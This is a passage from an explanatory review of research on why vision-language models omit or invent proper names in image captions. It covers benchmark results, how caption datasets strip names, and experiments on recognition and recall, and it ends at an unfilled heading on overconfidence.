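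Qwen2.5-VL-72B did only slightly better when asked for names, at 33.4%, but its captions contained four times as many correct ones. Its "know but cannot tell" score was 47.4%. The newer version therefore improved mostly at including names in captions, and much less at recognising characters. The closed models left fewer of the names they could give out of their captions, with scores of 30.9% for GPT-4o and 18.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

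The score printed for InternVL2.5-78B, 8.2%, can't be right. The model identified 19.1% of the characters when asked, but only 12.4% in its captions. Even if it also identified all of the latter when asked, its captions would miss 35% of the characters it could identify. The 8.2% was probably swapped with the 47.0% printed for image style.

Part of the gap may be due to the prompt. The caption prompt includes a request for known names, but it comes last in a list of six, after objects, scene, camera angle, style and lettering, and begins with "If you know". A model can therefore reasonably leave out a name that is only fairly certain. The direct question is only about the name and presupposes that the person has one. It also encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Some of the characters counted as known may therefore be lucky guesses, or names too uncertain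 to include in a caption.

Liu and colleagues used only one caption prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much a more insistent request would help. It would be easy to test putting the request first or asking for the name in a separate sentence. Captions can omit content even when the prompt hints at it. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that hinted at the categories of their questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's captions still lacked the answer to more than a quarter of the questions in the part of the test about scenes for robots, though these questions were not about names.

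Even a perfect prompt would leave most of the characters unnamed. Qwen2-VL-72B gives no name for 932 pictures in 1,000, and it could identify the character in at most 265 of those when asked. It doesn't recognise the characters in the remaining 667 or more, so a different prompt would not help it name them.

### Later scores

The open models in CAPability date from 2024 and early 2025. *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, March 2026) reused CAPability's character pictures, but with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024. During fine-tuning, the model wrote eight captions for each photograph, an image generator drew a new picture from each caption, and the captions whose pictures looked most like the original earned the highest rewards. The training photographs were about 83,000 everyday scenes from COCO.

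The character score rose from 54.83 before training to 58.73 with Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator, and to 62.67 with FLUX.1-dev. Two earlier methods built on the same idea scored lower: CyclePref scored 56.77, and RICO-Flash scored 48.14, below the model's score before training.

In the original test, Qwen2-VL-7B's recall for character names was 4.0%, its precision 83.3% and its F1 7.6%. Krestenitis and colleagues do not state which measure they report, so their score does not show that the model names over half of the characters. They also used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their other scores look most like precision. For object colour, for example, they give the untrained model 89.67, close to its original precision of 88.7% and far from its recall of 50.4%.

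If the character score is also precision, it is probably computed from only a few dozen captions, because Qwen2-VL-7B originally gave a name for fewer than 5% of the pictures. A gain of eight points could then come from a few names, and it wouldn't show whether the trained model names more characters than before. It might, because "Mickey Mouse" would help a generator redraw Mickey Mouse far more than "a cartoon mouse" would. But the model has few chances to learn this from everyday photographs.

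Later results are even harder to compare because the judge model has changed. Liu and colleagues' project page for the test lists GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4 Turbo. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses an open judge, Qwen3-30B, and treats a verdict of −1 as "couldn't decide", leaving those captions out of its recall. In the sample prompt from Liu and colleagues, −1 means a wrong answer. If Qwen3-30B also uses −1 this way, the calculation leaves out wrong names and recall is too high. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, recall would rise from 36.5% to 365/(365 + 325), or 52.9%.

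CapsBench tests captions of 200 images by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions from the caption alone. Some of the questions are about proper nouns, but Krestenitis and colleagues report only total scores. Qwen2-VL-7B's total rose from 74.17 to 77.25 with the better generator, which doesn't show whether the answers about names improved.

An example from CapsBench suggests that a caption can improve without naming the character. The image shows a man in a red suit with his arms outstretched before a cheering crowd in a city at night. He sounds very much like the title character of the 2019 film *Joker*. The original caption calls him "a man dressed in a red suit". The caption after training is longer and adds that he is "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader", but neither caption names him.

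### Names in news captions

In research on news captions, the model usually receives the article along with the photograph, and the newspaper's own caption serves as the reference. A program extracts named entities, such as people, places and organisations, from both captions and matches them. Precision is the share of names in the model's caption that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of names in the reference that also appear in the model's caption.

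Suppose the newspaper wrote "Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron in Berlin" and the model wrote "Angela Merkel in Paris". One of the model's two names matches, so its precision is 50%. It found one of the newspaper's three names, so its recall is 33%. With exact matching, "Merkel" alone would count as an error, and so would a correct name that the newspaper left out. Since the article often contains the names, a model can score well without recognising anyone in the photograph.

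News captions do allow researchers to count a kind of invention that CAPability can't detect. Every character picture in CAPability has a known name, so the test never shows a model an anonymous person to see whether it calls them a celebrity. Liu and colleagues compare their formulas with those of MUC-7, a 1998 evaluation of programs that extract information from text. MUC-7 has a fourth verdict, "spurious", for an answer where there should be none:

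precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + spurious)

In CAPability, the spurious count is always zero. Adding pictures of people and characters with no recorded name would change that, and a model that guessed names freely would lose precision on them.

*VIVECaption* (2026) handles unknown characters more directly, by giving its judge reference pictures of a fixed cast along with the image and caption. The judge therefore doesn't have to recognize the characters unaided. It is instructed to prefer "Unknown Character" to a name when the identity is uncertain. This method works for an animated film or a comic whose cast is already catalogued, but a test of arbitrary pictures would need a reference for every character that might appear.

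## How names are lost from training captions

Most training captions begin as alt text, the description a web page's maker attaches to an image for people who can't see it. Alt text contains many names because people usually post pictures of something in particular. It is also messy. The alt text for one photograph of a horse trailer included a model number and the length of a wall, and another image had only the words "The meaning of life". In *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, some web captions miss the content of the image entirely or describe something unrelated. Developers therefore filter alt text or have a model rewrite it, and either process can remove names.

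### Conceptual Captions

*Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google reduced more than 5 billion web images to a clean set of about 3.3 million with captions. Even the early filters tended to remove captions containing names. They discarded any caption that had no preposition, had too many capitalised words, or contained a word that occurs fewer than five times in the English Wikipedia. A museum label such as "Johannes Vermeer, The Milkmaid, c. 1660" would probably have failed the first two tests.

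Most of the captions that passed still contained proper names. The program looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced it with a more general term. It also deleted dates, locations and modifiers such as "Italian" in "Italian cuisine". An alt text that named Justin Timberlake, a 2017 music festival, the date, and the town of Franklin, Tennessee, became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". In a caption about a film premiere, Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart became "actors". A caption for two sculptures by Duncan McKellar became "sculptures by person".

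The program discarded about a fifth of the captions, which were too short or garbled after these changes. It then kept only captions in which every type of thing mentioned appeared more than 100 times across the whole set, which removed even some ordinary words, such as "baguette".

Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* gives two reasons for replacing the names. Some names can't be inferred from the image. Others can, but Google considered it extremely difficult for a model to learn fine-grained identification and fluent description at the same time, and recommended treating names as a separate task. This was reasonable for the small captioning models of 2018. Nebbia and Kovashka (2023), in *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*, later found that replacing names with general words in captions from Wikipedia and the New York Times also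 helped a model learn to recognise the objects they were interested in. The label "person" is more useful than "Duncan McKellar" for learning to find a person in a picture.

### Synthetic captions and CapsFusion

The loss spread when models trained on such data began to generate training captions for other models. BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, was trained largely on Conceptual Captions and on COCO, whose human captions contain almost no names. It then generated the captions for LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million images. These synthetic captions, generated by one model and used to train another, were tidier than alt text, but a picture whose alt text named a singer might now have only "a man singing on a stage".

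In *CAPSFUSION*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how captions affect the models trained on them. They trained the same vision-language model several times on the same images, changing only the captions, which were raw (the original alt text), synthetic (written by BLIP) or fused. To make the fused captions, they first had ChatGPT merge a million pairs of raw and synthetic captions, with instructions to keep the real-world details of the raw caption and the good sentence structure of the synthetic one. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, to do the same job more cheaply. Human judges compared the two models' captions in 100 cases and rated LLaMA's as good as ChatGPT's or better in 80. The fine-tuned model produced about 121 million fused captions in 12 days on 128 graphics cards.

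The synthetic captions were much more repetitive than the raw or fused ones. For a sample of 10 million images, they contained about 10 million different three-word sequences, compared with about 55 million in the raw captions and 71 million in the fused ones.

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on four sets of images with human reference captions. The table follows the usual practice in papers of multiplying CIDEr scores by 100, so a score of 115.7 is 1.157 on the ten-point scale. The column headings give the number of training pairs in millions.

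| Training captions | COCO, 10 | COCO, 50 | COCO, 100 | NoCaps, 100 | TextCaps, 100 | Flickr30K, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Synthetic | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 | 81.6 | 46.5 | 57.4 |
| Half raw, half synthetic | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 77.9 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| Fused | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 73.0 |

With synthetic captions, the COCO score fell as the training set grew. Yu and colleagues found that these captions typically stopped helping after about 30 million pairs. With raw captions, the model kept improving but started from a much lower level. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of nine visual skills, the model scored 48.7% when trained on raw captions, 43.2% on synthetic captions, and 49.8% on fused captions.

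None of these scores measures whether a model gets names right. COCO's reference captions contain hardly any names, so a model gains nothing there by naming Timberlake. The closest test is reading text in images, since that text can include names. Models trained on synthetic captions did worse than those trained on raw ones on TextCaps, where captions should mention text in the image. They also did worse on SEED-Bench's text questions, scoring 12.9% against 34.1%, but there are only 85 such questions, and random guessing would get about a quarter right.

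The evidence on names consists of selected examples. In these, the models trained on raw and fused captions identified celebrities and famous artworks, matched a literary work to its author, and gave the location of an event. The model trained on synthetic captions used only general words, and Yu and colleagues write that it had "totally lost such capabilities". The examples are persuasive about the kind of change, but they don't show how often the other models gave right or wrong names.

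The paper's term for this effect, "World Knowledge Loss", is also somewhat misleading. In the main runs, Yu and colleagues trained only the projector. The weights of the language model, LLaMA-2-7B, didn't change, so it can't have lost any knowledge of Justin Timberlake. The projector had never learned to turn a picture of him into input that would lead the language model to write his name. When the researchers also trained the language model, on 10 million pairs, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in text, fell from 45.8% to 42.9% with synthetic captions and to 43.7% with raw ones. Most of the loss on that test therefore came from training on captions of any kind.

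### KnowCap

A model can also learn names from web captions and then stop using them. Captioning models of that period were usually pretrained on many web images with their alt text, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of careful captions, typically COCO. In *Beyond Generic*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affected the models' use of names.

Their test set, KnowCap, has 1,424 images for 240 keywords: 89 landmarks, 71 brands, 35 foods and 45 film characters. ChatGPT suggested the keywords, which include the Eiffel Tower, Chevrolet, sushi and Batman. All are well known, and more than 96% occur over 50 times in CC12M, a widely used pretraining set. The foods, about one keyword in seven, are mostly common nouns rather than proper names.

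Each image has about three reference captions written by people, and more than 95% of these captions contain a keyword. However, the annotators received the keyword along with the image, so the captions show how people use a name when they already know it. They don't measure how often people would recognise the subject unaided.

Cheng and colleagues measured the share of captions that contained a valid keyword. Fine-tuning on COCO lowered the share from 43.8% to 34.0% for the model OFA and from 32.7% to 21.9% for BLIP, though the captions became more fluent and their CIDEr scores rose. For a third model, GIT, the share rose from 34.6% to 55.6%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that GIT's captions had been too short to include many names before fine-tuning.

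Their remedy, K-Replay, mixes a reminder of the names into fine-tuning. They took 5,000 pretraining images whose alt text contained one of 120 keywords, and trained the model on these alongside COCO. The alt text itself was too noisy to imitate, so they rewarded the model only for getting the keyword in somewhere. Suppose the keyword has tokens w₁ to wₙ. For each token, they add up its probability over all T steps of the caption:

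P(wᵢ) = p₁(wᵢ) + p₂(wᵢ) + … + p_T(wᵢ)

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then

L_know = −Σ log σ(P(wᵢ)) + Σ (1 − P(wᵢ))²

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term falls as the keyword becomes more likely anywhere in the caption. The second keeps each sum close to 1, so that the model doesn't repeat "Taj Mahal" throughout. The full loss adds this to the ordinary loss on COCO captions and to a third term that keeps the output close to that of a normally fine-tuned model:

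L = L_COCO + λ₁ L_know + λ₂ L_distil

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The third term is meant to limit invention, because the normally fine-tuned model writes generic captions with few false details.

| Model | Keyword given, normal fine-tuning | Keyword given, K-Replay | Same, on keywords not in the 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 34.0% | 54.5% | 33.7% → 52.9% |
| BLIP | 21.9% | 50.3% | 25.6% → 47.9% |
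| GIT | 55.6% | 68.0% | 59.2% → 68.8% |

The last column is the most informative because K-Replay can't have taught the models the names it covers. None of the 5,000 images had those names as keywords. The models must already have linked the names to pictures, but ordinary fine-tuning had taught them to write captions without names. For OFA, even 120 images, one for each keyword, produced a clear gain. When Cheng and colleagues kept 5,000 images but used only 10 keywords, OFA's performance on KnowCap dropped sharply. The COCO scores barely changed, so the models had not started adding names to many ordinary scenes.

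This is the gap that Liu and colleagues later called "know but cannot tell", and it suggests one reason for the gap. But KnowCap's measure credits valid keywords without separately counting wrong ones, so part of K-Replay's gain could come with extra invented names. OFA's CIDEr score on KnowCap rose from 78.7 to 99.6, which makes a large number of wrong names unlikely, but CIDEr is poor at detecting a single wrong name.

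### How current open models handle alt text

Developers now generally recaption their web images with much better models than BLIP. Whether the new caption keeps a name depends largely on whether the recaptioning model receives the alt text along with the image.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B rewrites each web caption for Qwen3-VL's training data, using both the image and its original text. The Qwen team also built a separate training set of real and fictional things, such as animals, landmarks and products, whose rewritten captions name the main subject and then describe it. Well-known subjects appear more often than obscure ones in this set, so the model gets more practice with them. The report gives no figure for how many names remain after rewriting. The team also removed duplicates by comparing only the new captions. Two different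 paintings of a woman at a window could therefore be mistaken for duplicates if their new captions omitted the titles, and one could be removed from the data.

Moonshot has been more cautious about synthetic captions. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes strict limits on their share, to reduce "hallucination stemming from insufficient real-world knowledge". *Kimi K2.5*, the report on Kimi-VL's successor, lists both alt text and synthetic captions among the vision encoder's training texts but doesn't give the proportions. Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3% on WorldVQA, Moonshot's own test of visual knowledge, while the largest Qwen3-VL scored 23.5%. Keeping more original text may have contributed to the difference, but Kimi K2.5 also has more than four times as many parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

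The developers of Keye-VL, an open model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, keep a web caption if CLIP rates it as a close match to the image. They replace low-scoring captions with new ones written by models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B (*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report*, 2025). CLIP is more likely to recognise a famous name than an obscure one, so this filter probably favours web captions about well-known subjects.

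Other recaptioning uses no alt text. For *MONET*, the open model InternVL3-8B received each image with only the prompt "Describe this image", so any name in its captions has to come from the model's knowledge or from lettering in the picture. In Fanelli and colleagues' study, a similar prompt produced many captions without names even for famous paintings. Omissions would presumably be more common with random pictures from the web.

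### Does keeping the names help?

*BLIP3-KALE* (2024) was an early attempt to combine synthetic captions with facts from alt text. Models trained on it did better on standard tests, but its captions still contained invented details, especially for images with a lot of text. A later paper from Tencent, *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), measured recognition by subject. The researchers had GPT-4o describe each image and then revise the description using the image's alt text, adding a name only if it could be inferred from the image. People corrected the results and kept about 43,000. The researchers used these to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B as a recaptioning model, then trained it further to prefer captions with fewer false details.

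To test the captions, they trained new models on 20 million images with alt text, with captions by the original Qwen2-VL-7B, or with captions by their improved version. They also trained one on all 100 million of their improved captions. The models had to identify the subjects of 1,197 pictures in 20 categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the scores, in per cent, for the five categories that depend most on names:

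| Training captions | Celebrities | Art | Games | Films | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text, 20 million | 22.7 | 29.5 | 25.3 | 17.1 | 36.8 |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B, 20 million | 34.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| Improved version, 20 million | 27.1 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 45.3 |
| Improved version, 100 million | 39.0 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 |

Alt text did worse here than the original Qwen2-VL-7B's captions in four of the five categories, so synthetic captions don't always remove names. Qwen2-VL probably did better because it had already learned many famous names and uses some of them unprompted, whereas BLIP had learned a style without names. CapsFusion's result therefore doesn't apply to every synthetic caption written today.

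The gain from trying to preserve names is less clear. If the categories are about equal in size, each has around 60 pictures, so a seven-point difference is only about four pictures. Averaged over the five categories, the improved captions scored 34.6 and the original Qwen2-VL-7B's captions 32.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on five times as many images raised the average much more, to 44.3.

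The rule for adding names also favours works that the recaptioning model can already recognise. A title can rarely be inferred from the picture alone, so a model that follows the rule will keep *The Milkmaid* if it recognises the Vermeer, but will tend to drop the correct title of an obscure painting, even though the alt text supplies it. A model trained on these captions then has little chance to learn the missing names.

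### Silence and wrong names

The absence of names from training captions is a good explanation for why models omit them. Training makes the words of each caption more probable for its image, so a model trained on thousands of images of singers captioned "pop artist" will write "pop artist". But this training does not make the model more likely to write "Justin Bieber".

Sharma and colleagues trained a model on cleaned alt text before names were replaced, to show why they thought the replacement was necessary. Given a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes at the Sydney Entertainment Centre, the model described Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards. This is a single example from an old, small model, but it shows that keeping names in training captions can lead a model to invent names instead of omitting them, because this one had learned that captions of singers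 contain a name without learning to tell the singers apart.

In a similar case, Qwen2-VL-2B identified Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass* as his *Olympia*. The model had evidently learned some of Manet's titles, so a complete absence of titles from its training can't be the cause. It might have seen too few captions to match the right title to the painting, but that alone wouldn't explain why it guessed instead of leaving the title out. Moonshot's reason for limiting synthetic captions assumes that gaps in knowledge lead to invention. This is plausible, but the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* describes no experiment comparing how often names are invented with and without the limit.

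Incorrect training captions can cause wrong names more directly. In CapsFusion, the language model merged the two captions without receiving the image, so it couldn't detect alt text that belonged to a different picture, and its instructions were to keep the details. Such errors can pass from one model to the next. GPT-4o judged only 29.7% of the captions in Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier synthetic dataset, to be free of false details. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 20 million of those captions, only 33.8% of its own captions were free of such errors, compared with 73.9% for the model trained on their improved captions. These figures cover visual details of every kind, and the scores for celebrities and art don't separate a wrong name from a missing one, so the share of invented names that comes from bad training captions is unknown.

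## Why a model gives the wrong name

Missing and faulty training captions explain some wrong names, but a model can also misname a picture even when it has learned the right name. To name a drawing of Donald Duck, a model's vision encoder has to turn the drawing into vectors that differ from those of other cartoon ducks, and its language model has to connect those vectors with the name "Donald Duck". The model then has to write the name if the evidence is strong and leave it out if it isn't.

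If the encoder blurs the difference between two ducks, the language model can't recover it. If the encoder preserves the difference but the link to the right name is weak, the model may assign a higher probability to a more famous duck's name. If the model writes its best guess even when the evidence is weak, both problems lead to an invented name rather than no name. These steps don't happen in separate parts of the network, so researchers tell them apart indirectly, by asking the same question in different ways or by changing the vectors partway through the network.

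### WorldVQA

The most direct test of naming is WorldVQA, which Moonshot released in January 2026. It has 3,500 questions, each about what one picture shows (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, *WorldVQA*, 2026). The questions fall into nine categories: nature, places, culture, objects, vehicles, entertainment, brands, sports and people. About two thirds are in English and the rest in Chinese. The samples in Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* ask for the name of a bird (the chestnut shortwing), an airline logo (EgyptAir), an animated film (*Your Name*) and a video game character (Bayle the Dread).

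The pictures contain no labels, watermarks or other text that would give away the answer. General words count as wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise. Zhou and colleagues also discarded pictures that were near-copies of ones in two large web collections that developers often use for training, and replaced them with new pictures of the same things, taken from videos. Gemini 3 Pro checked that each picture was clear and allowed only one answer. A person who didn't know the expected answer also answered each question. The researchers reviewed every disagreement and removed questions with factual errors or ambiguous pictures. They don't report how often the person was right, so there is no human score for comparison.

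An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. Human reviewers disagreed with 3 of the 160 grades they checked. The table shows the results for the 3,000 questions that aren't about people. The last column gives the F1 score for entertainment questions alone, which equals the share of right answers if a model answers every question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Entertainment |
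|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 47.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 51.6% | 2.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 24.5% | 59.2% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 19.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.7% | 82.3% | 0.0% | 12.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 14.8% | 85.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% |

The Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V models answered almost every question, so nearly all their failures were wrong answers. Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.1 had about the same share of right answers, but GPT-5.1 declined to answer about one question in six and gave far fewer wrong answers.

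Some wrong answers are general words, such as "flower" for a freesia, rather than invented names. Zhou and colleagues found that models often gave such answers to questions about nature and culture, but they don't report exact numbers. Models are less likely to give a general word when asked for a film's title or a character's name, so most of the wrong answers about entertainment are probably invented names. Qwen3-VL-32B would have got about 449 of the 511 entertainment questions wrong.

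Every open model except Kimi K2.5 did worst on entertainment among the eight categories in the overall score. This doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' description of current models as "pop-culture savvy", with nature and culture as their weak areas.

Zhou and colleagues made WorldVQA harder by filtering its questions, so its scores are not error rates for ordinary pictures. They tried the questions on five leading models, removed every question that all five got right, and then randomly dropped some of the other easy ones. For 28% of the remaining questions, none of the five models gave the right answer.

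Kimi K2.5 may have had an advantage because Moonshot made both the model and the test. The initial names in the test came from Moonshot's internal lists, and the researchers used GPT and Kimi models to suggest more, so the test may include too many names that Kimi models know. Gemini 3 Pro, a rival's model, still scored slightly higher, but Kimi K2.5's lead over the other open models might be smaller on a test made by someone else.

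In a caption, a model can leave out the name, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B usually did in CAPability. The same lack of knowledge could therefore lead a model to omit a name in a caption but invent one when answering a question. If so, a caption prompt that requires names would make the model invent some where it would otherwise have left them out.

### Rare names and newer models

Models did worse on rare names. Zhou and colleagues ranked the names by how often they occur in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Questions that most of the five models answered correctly were mainly about common names, while questions that none answered correctly were more often about rare ones.

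They conclude that the hard questions are hard because models lack the knowledge, not because the pictures are unclear, which the human checks make unlikely. However, a rare bird may also look very similar to several common ones, so the ranking can't show whether the encoder failed to distinguish them or the language model had a weak link to the name.

Later scores are difficult to compare. *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 51.0% on a variant called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer", which presumably doesn't let the model decline to answer. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro, 58.1% for what appears to be StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash, and 55.98% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 therefore scored higher than its successor, Kimi K3, but the settings differ too much to say whether Kimi K3 is worse at naming. All these scores are below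 60%, so the test remains difficult for new models.

Small open models score much lower. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two on English questions from WorldVQA. Qwen3.5-4B got 17.5% right and Qwen3.5-9B got 20.5%. These scores are close to those of the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B in the original test, though the questions and the judge were different.

### Failing to see and failing to recall

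Min and colleagues also investigated why models answer wrongly. They used ViQuAE, a set of 1,257 questions about people, places and things identified only by a picture. A question might ask when "this tower" was built, so the model has to recognise the tower and then recall the date. The researchers tested four open models that write out reasoning before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B.

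A model judge read the reasoning behind each wrong answer. On average, the tested model had misidentified the subject in 76.3% of cases. When the question named the subject instead, the models answered 84.9% of these cases correctly. Giving the name therefore corrected about 65% of all the errors, so the models usually knew the fact but had failed to identify the subject.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model identified the subject of the picture. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the ViQuAE questions correctly but named the subject of only 41.6% of the same pictures when asked directly. The wording of the questions probably narrows the possible answers.

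Another experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that many naming failures happen after the encoder has processed the image. They asked each model to name the subject of a picture eight times, sampling its answers at random, and selected the pictures whose subject it named correctly at least once but not every time. The encoder produces the same vectors in all eight runs, so unless the correct answers were lucky guesses, the vectors must have contained enough information for the right name, and the language model used it in only some runs.

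The researchers then took a line of reasoning that had led to a wrong name, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong guess, and had the model continue from there eight times. Compared with inserting nothing, a general description of the picture raised the share of correct names by 2.1 percentage points, and a distinctive detail raised it by 13.3 points. When they inserted the sentence after the wrong guess, the detail raised the share by 7.2 points, while the general description made no real difference (−0.7 points).

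One example is a painting of two bearded men in a dim room. In one line of reasoning, the model described the men as scholars in discussion and gave the title as *The Two Doctors*. In another, it used the two keys beside the seated man, a traditional attribute of Saint Peter, to correctly identify the men as Saints Peter and Paul. Describing the robes and the room in more detail wouldn't have helped, because many pictures of bearded men have similar robes and settings.

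The inserted details were strong hints. A much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was given the answer and proposed them, and the researchers kept only those that let GPT-6 Luna recall the name without the picture. The experiment shows that the models could often give the name when they had a good clue, but not that they would find the clue on their own. Many pictures also have no such clue. Min and colleagues found one for only 30.4% of the WorldVQA questions they used. Qwen3.5-9B answered 30.3% of the questions with a clue correctly, compared with 16.3% of the rest.

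Chance also affects whether a model gives the right name. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right name for about 970 of 2,264 pictures in an average run, but for only 693 in all eight runs. More than a quarter of the right names in an average run were therefore for pictures that it got wrong in at least one other run.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that recognition is the main problem. The researchers asked four open models from 2024 and 2025 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models failed to recognise the subject in only 9.2% to 22.7% of cases. In about 37%, they recognised it but answered wrongly even when the question included its name. In another 14.4% to 21.0%, they recognised it but answered correctly only when the question included its name.

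The two studies differ in what they count as recognition. Vo and colleagues supplied the name, asking questions such as "Is this Mukden Palace?" A model passed if it answered yes to the right name and no to three others of the same type, chosen at random. It could therefore pass without being able to produce the name itself, and usually without having to reject a lookalike. They also removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture, which left harder questions about facts. A captioning model has to produce the name without being given it, so the results from Min and colleagues are the better guide to wrong names in captions.

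### The same fact from a picture and from a name

A model that can identify the subject of a picture may still recall less about it from the picture than from its name in text. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested each model only on pictures it could identify and questions it could answer when given both the picture and the name. The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly when given only the name, but 42.05% when given only the picture. These were older models, including several versions of LLaVA and the closed GPT-4V.

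In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues found a much smaller gap in some newer models. They tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, again using only pictures the model could identify. For models made by attaching an encoder to an existing language model, they asked the original language model the text questions. The last two columns show the results when they prompted the models to reason step by step.

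| Model | Picture | Name in text | Picture, with reasoning | Name in text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% | 30% | 18% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 31% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 30% | 43% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53% | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Venhoff and colleagues explain the gap by where in the network the model works out what the picture shows. A language model normally recalls facts about a name in its early layers. In three LLaVA models, a simple classifier could identify the subject from the vectors only in the middle and late layers, too late for the early ones to use. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it could do so from the start. (The classifier used 50 ordinary categories of object, so it didn't test whether individual proper names emerge equally early.)

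To test this explanation, the researchers took the early-layer outputs that the original language models produced for the name and copied them into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers that the original language models got right but the LLaVA models got wrong, while copying the outputs to random positions corrected 16%. Late recognition therefore seems to be part of the cause, but much of the gap remains unexplained.

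An earlier study also found evidence against this explanation. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared subjects that two LLaVA-type models could identify early with those that took longer. The performance gap between questions that showed the subject in a picture and questions that gave its name was no smaller for the subjects identified early.

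Cohen and colleagues also showed how a model can go from giving the right name to giving none, and then to inventing one. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, to identify the person in a picture of the basketball player LeBron James, while blocking information from the image from reaching the text positions in more and more of the early layers. With the first 10 or so layers blocked, the model still gave the right name. With about 19 blocked, it described a man holding a basketball, and with 21, a man in a suit and tie. The right name briefly returned at 22, but at 29 the model described a man named "Mike".

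The model also described a picture of Donald Trump as a man named "Mike" once about 30 layers were blocked. The two pictures share nothing that could suggest the name, except that both show a man. "Mike" is presumably likely in the language model's output after "a man named". Blocking layers damages the model artificially, but the result shows that a model can still give a name when it has no visual evidence for one.

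The gap also affects what follows a wrong name in a caption. Once a model has written "*The Lacemaker*", it can recall facts about that painting from the written name, even if the picture shows *The Milkmaid*. Models that recall facts better from text than from pictures seem especially likely to add the wrong painting's date or museum, though none of these experiments tested whole captions.

### Modal Aphasia

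A model may also be able to draw something that it can't describe. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked the closed ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. It received only the film's title each time.

The researchers checked the drawings and the descriptions against a list of requirements for each poster. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, the description had Harry holding a lit wand, while the real poster shows him with a sword. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, not omissions, even though the prompt asked for accuracy over completeness. Invented characters and other major fabrications occurred only in the descriptions.

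ChatGPT-5's design isn't public, so a separate image generator might have memorized the posters. Aerni and colleagues think this is unlikely, and they ran a controlled version of the experiment with Janus-Pro and Harmon, two open models that can draw and write. They trained the models to draw 600 invented people from their names, changing only the weights of the language model. The trained models drew features such as hair and eye colour mostly correctly. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were right only about a third as often as in their drawings, which was little better than guessing.

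A similar split appeared with made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, but did worse than chance when asked which position the word meant.

This is the reverse of captioning, because the model starts from the name instead of the picture. It shows that training a model to get from a name to a picture doesn't automatically let it put the same knowledge into words, so a model that can draw a character on request may still fail to name that character in a caption. It doesn't show how often models misname posters they are shown.

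### Overconfidence and declining to answer

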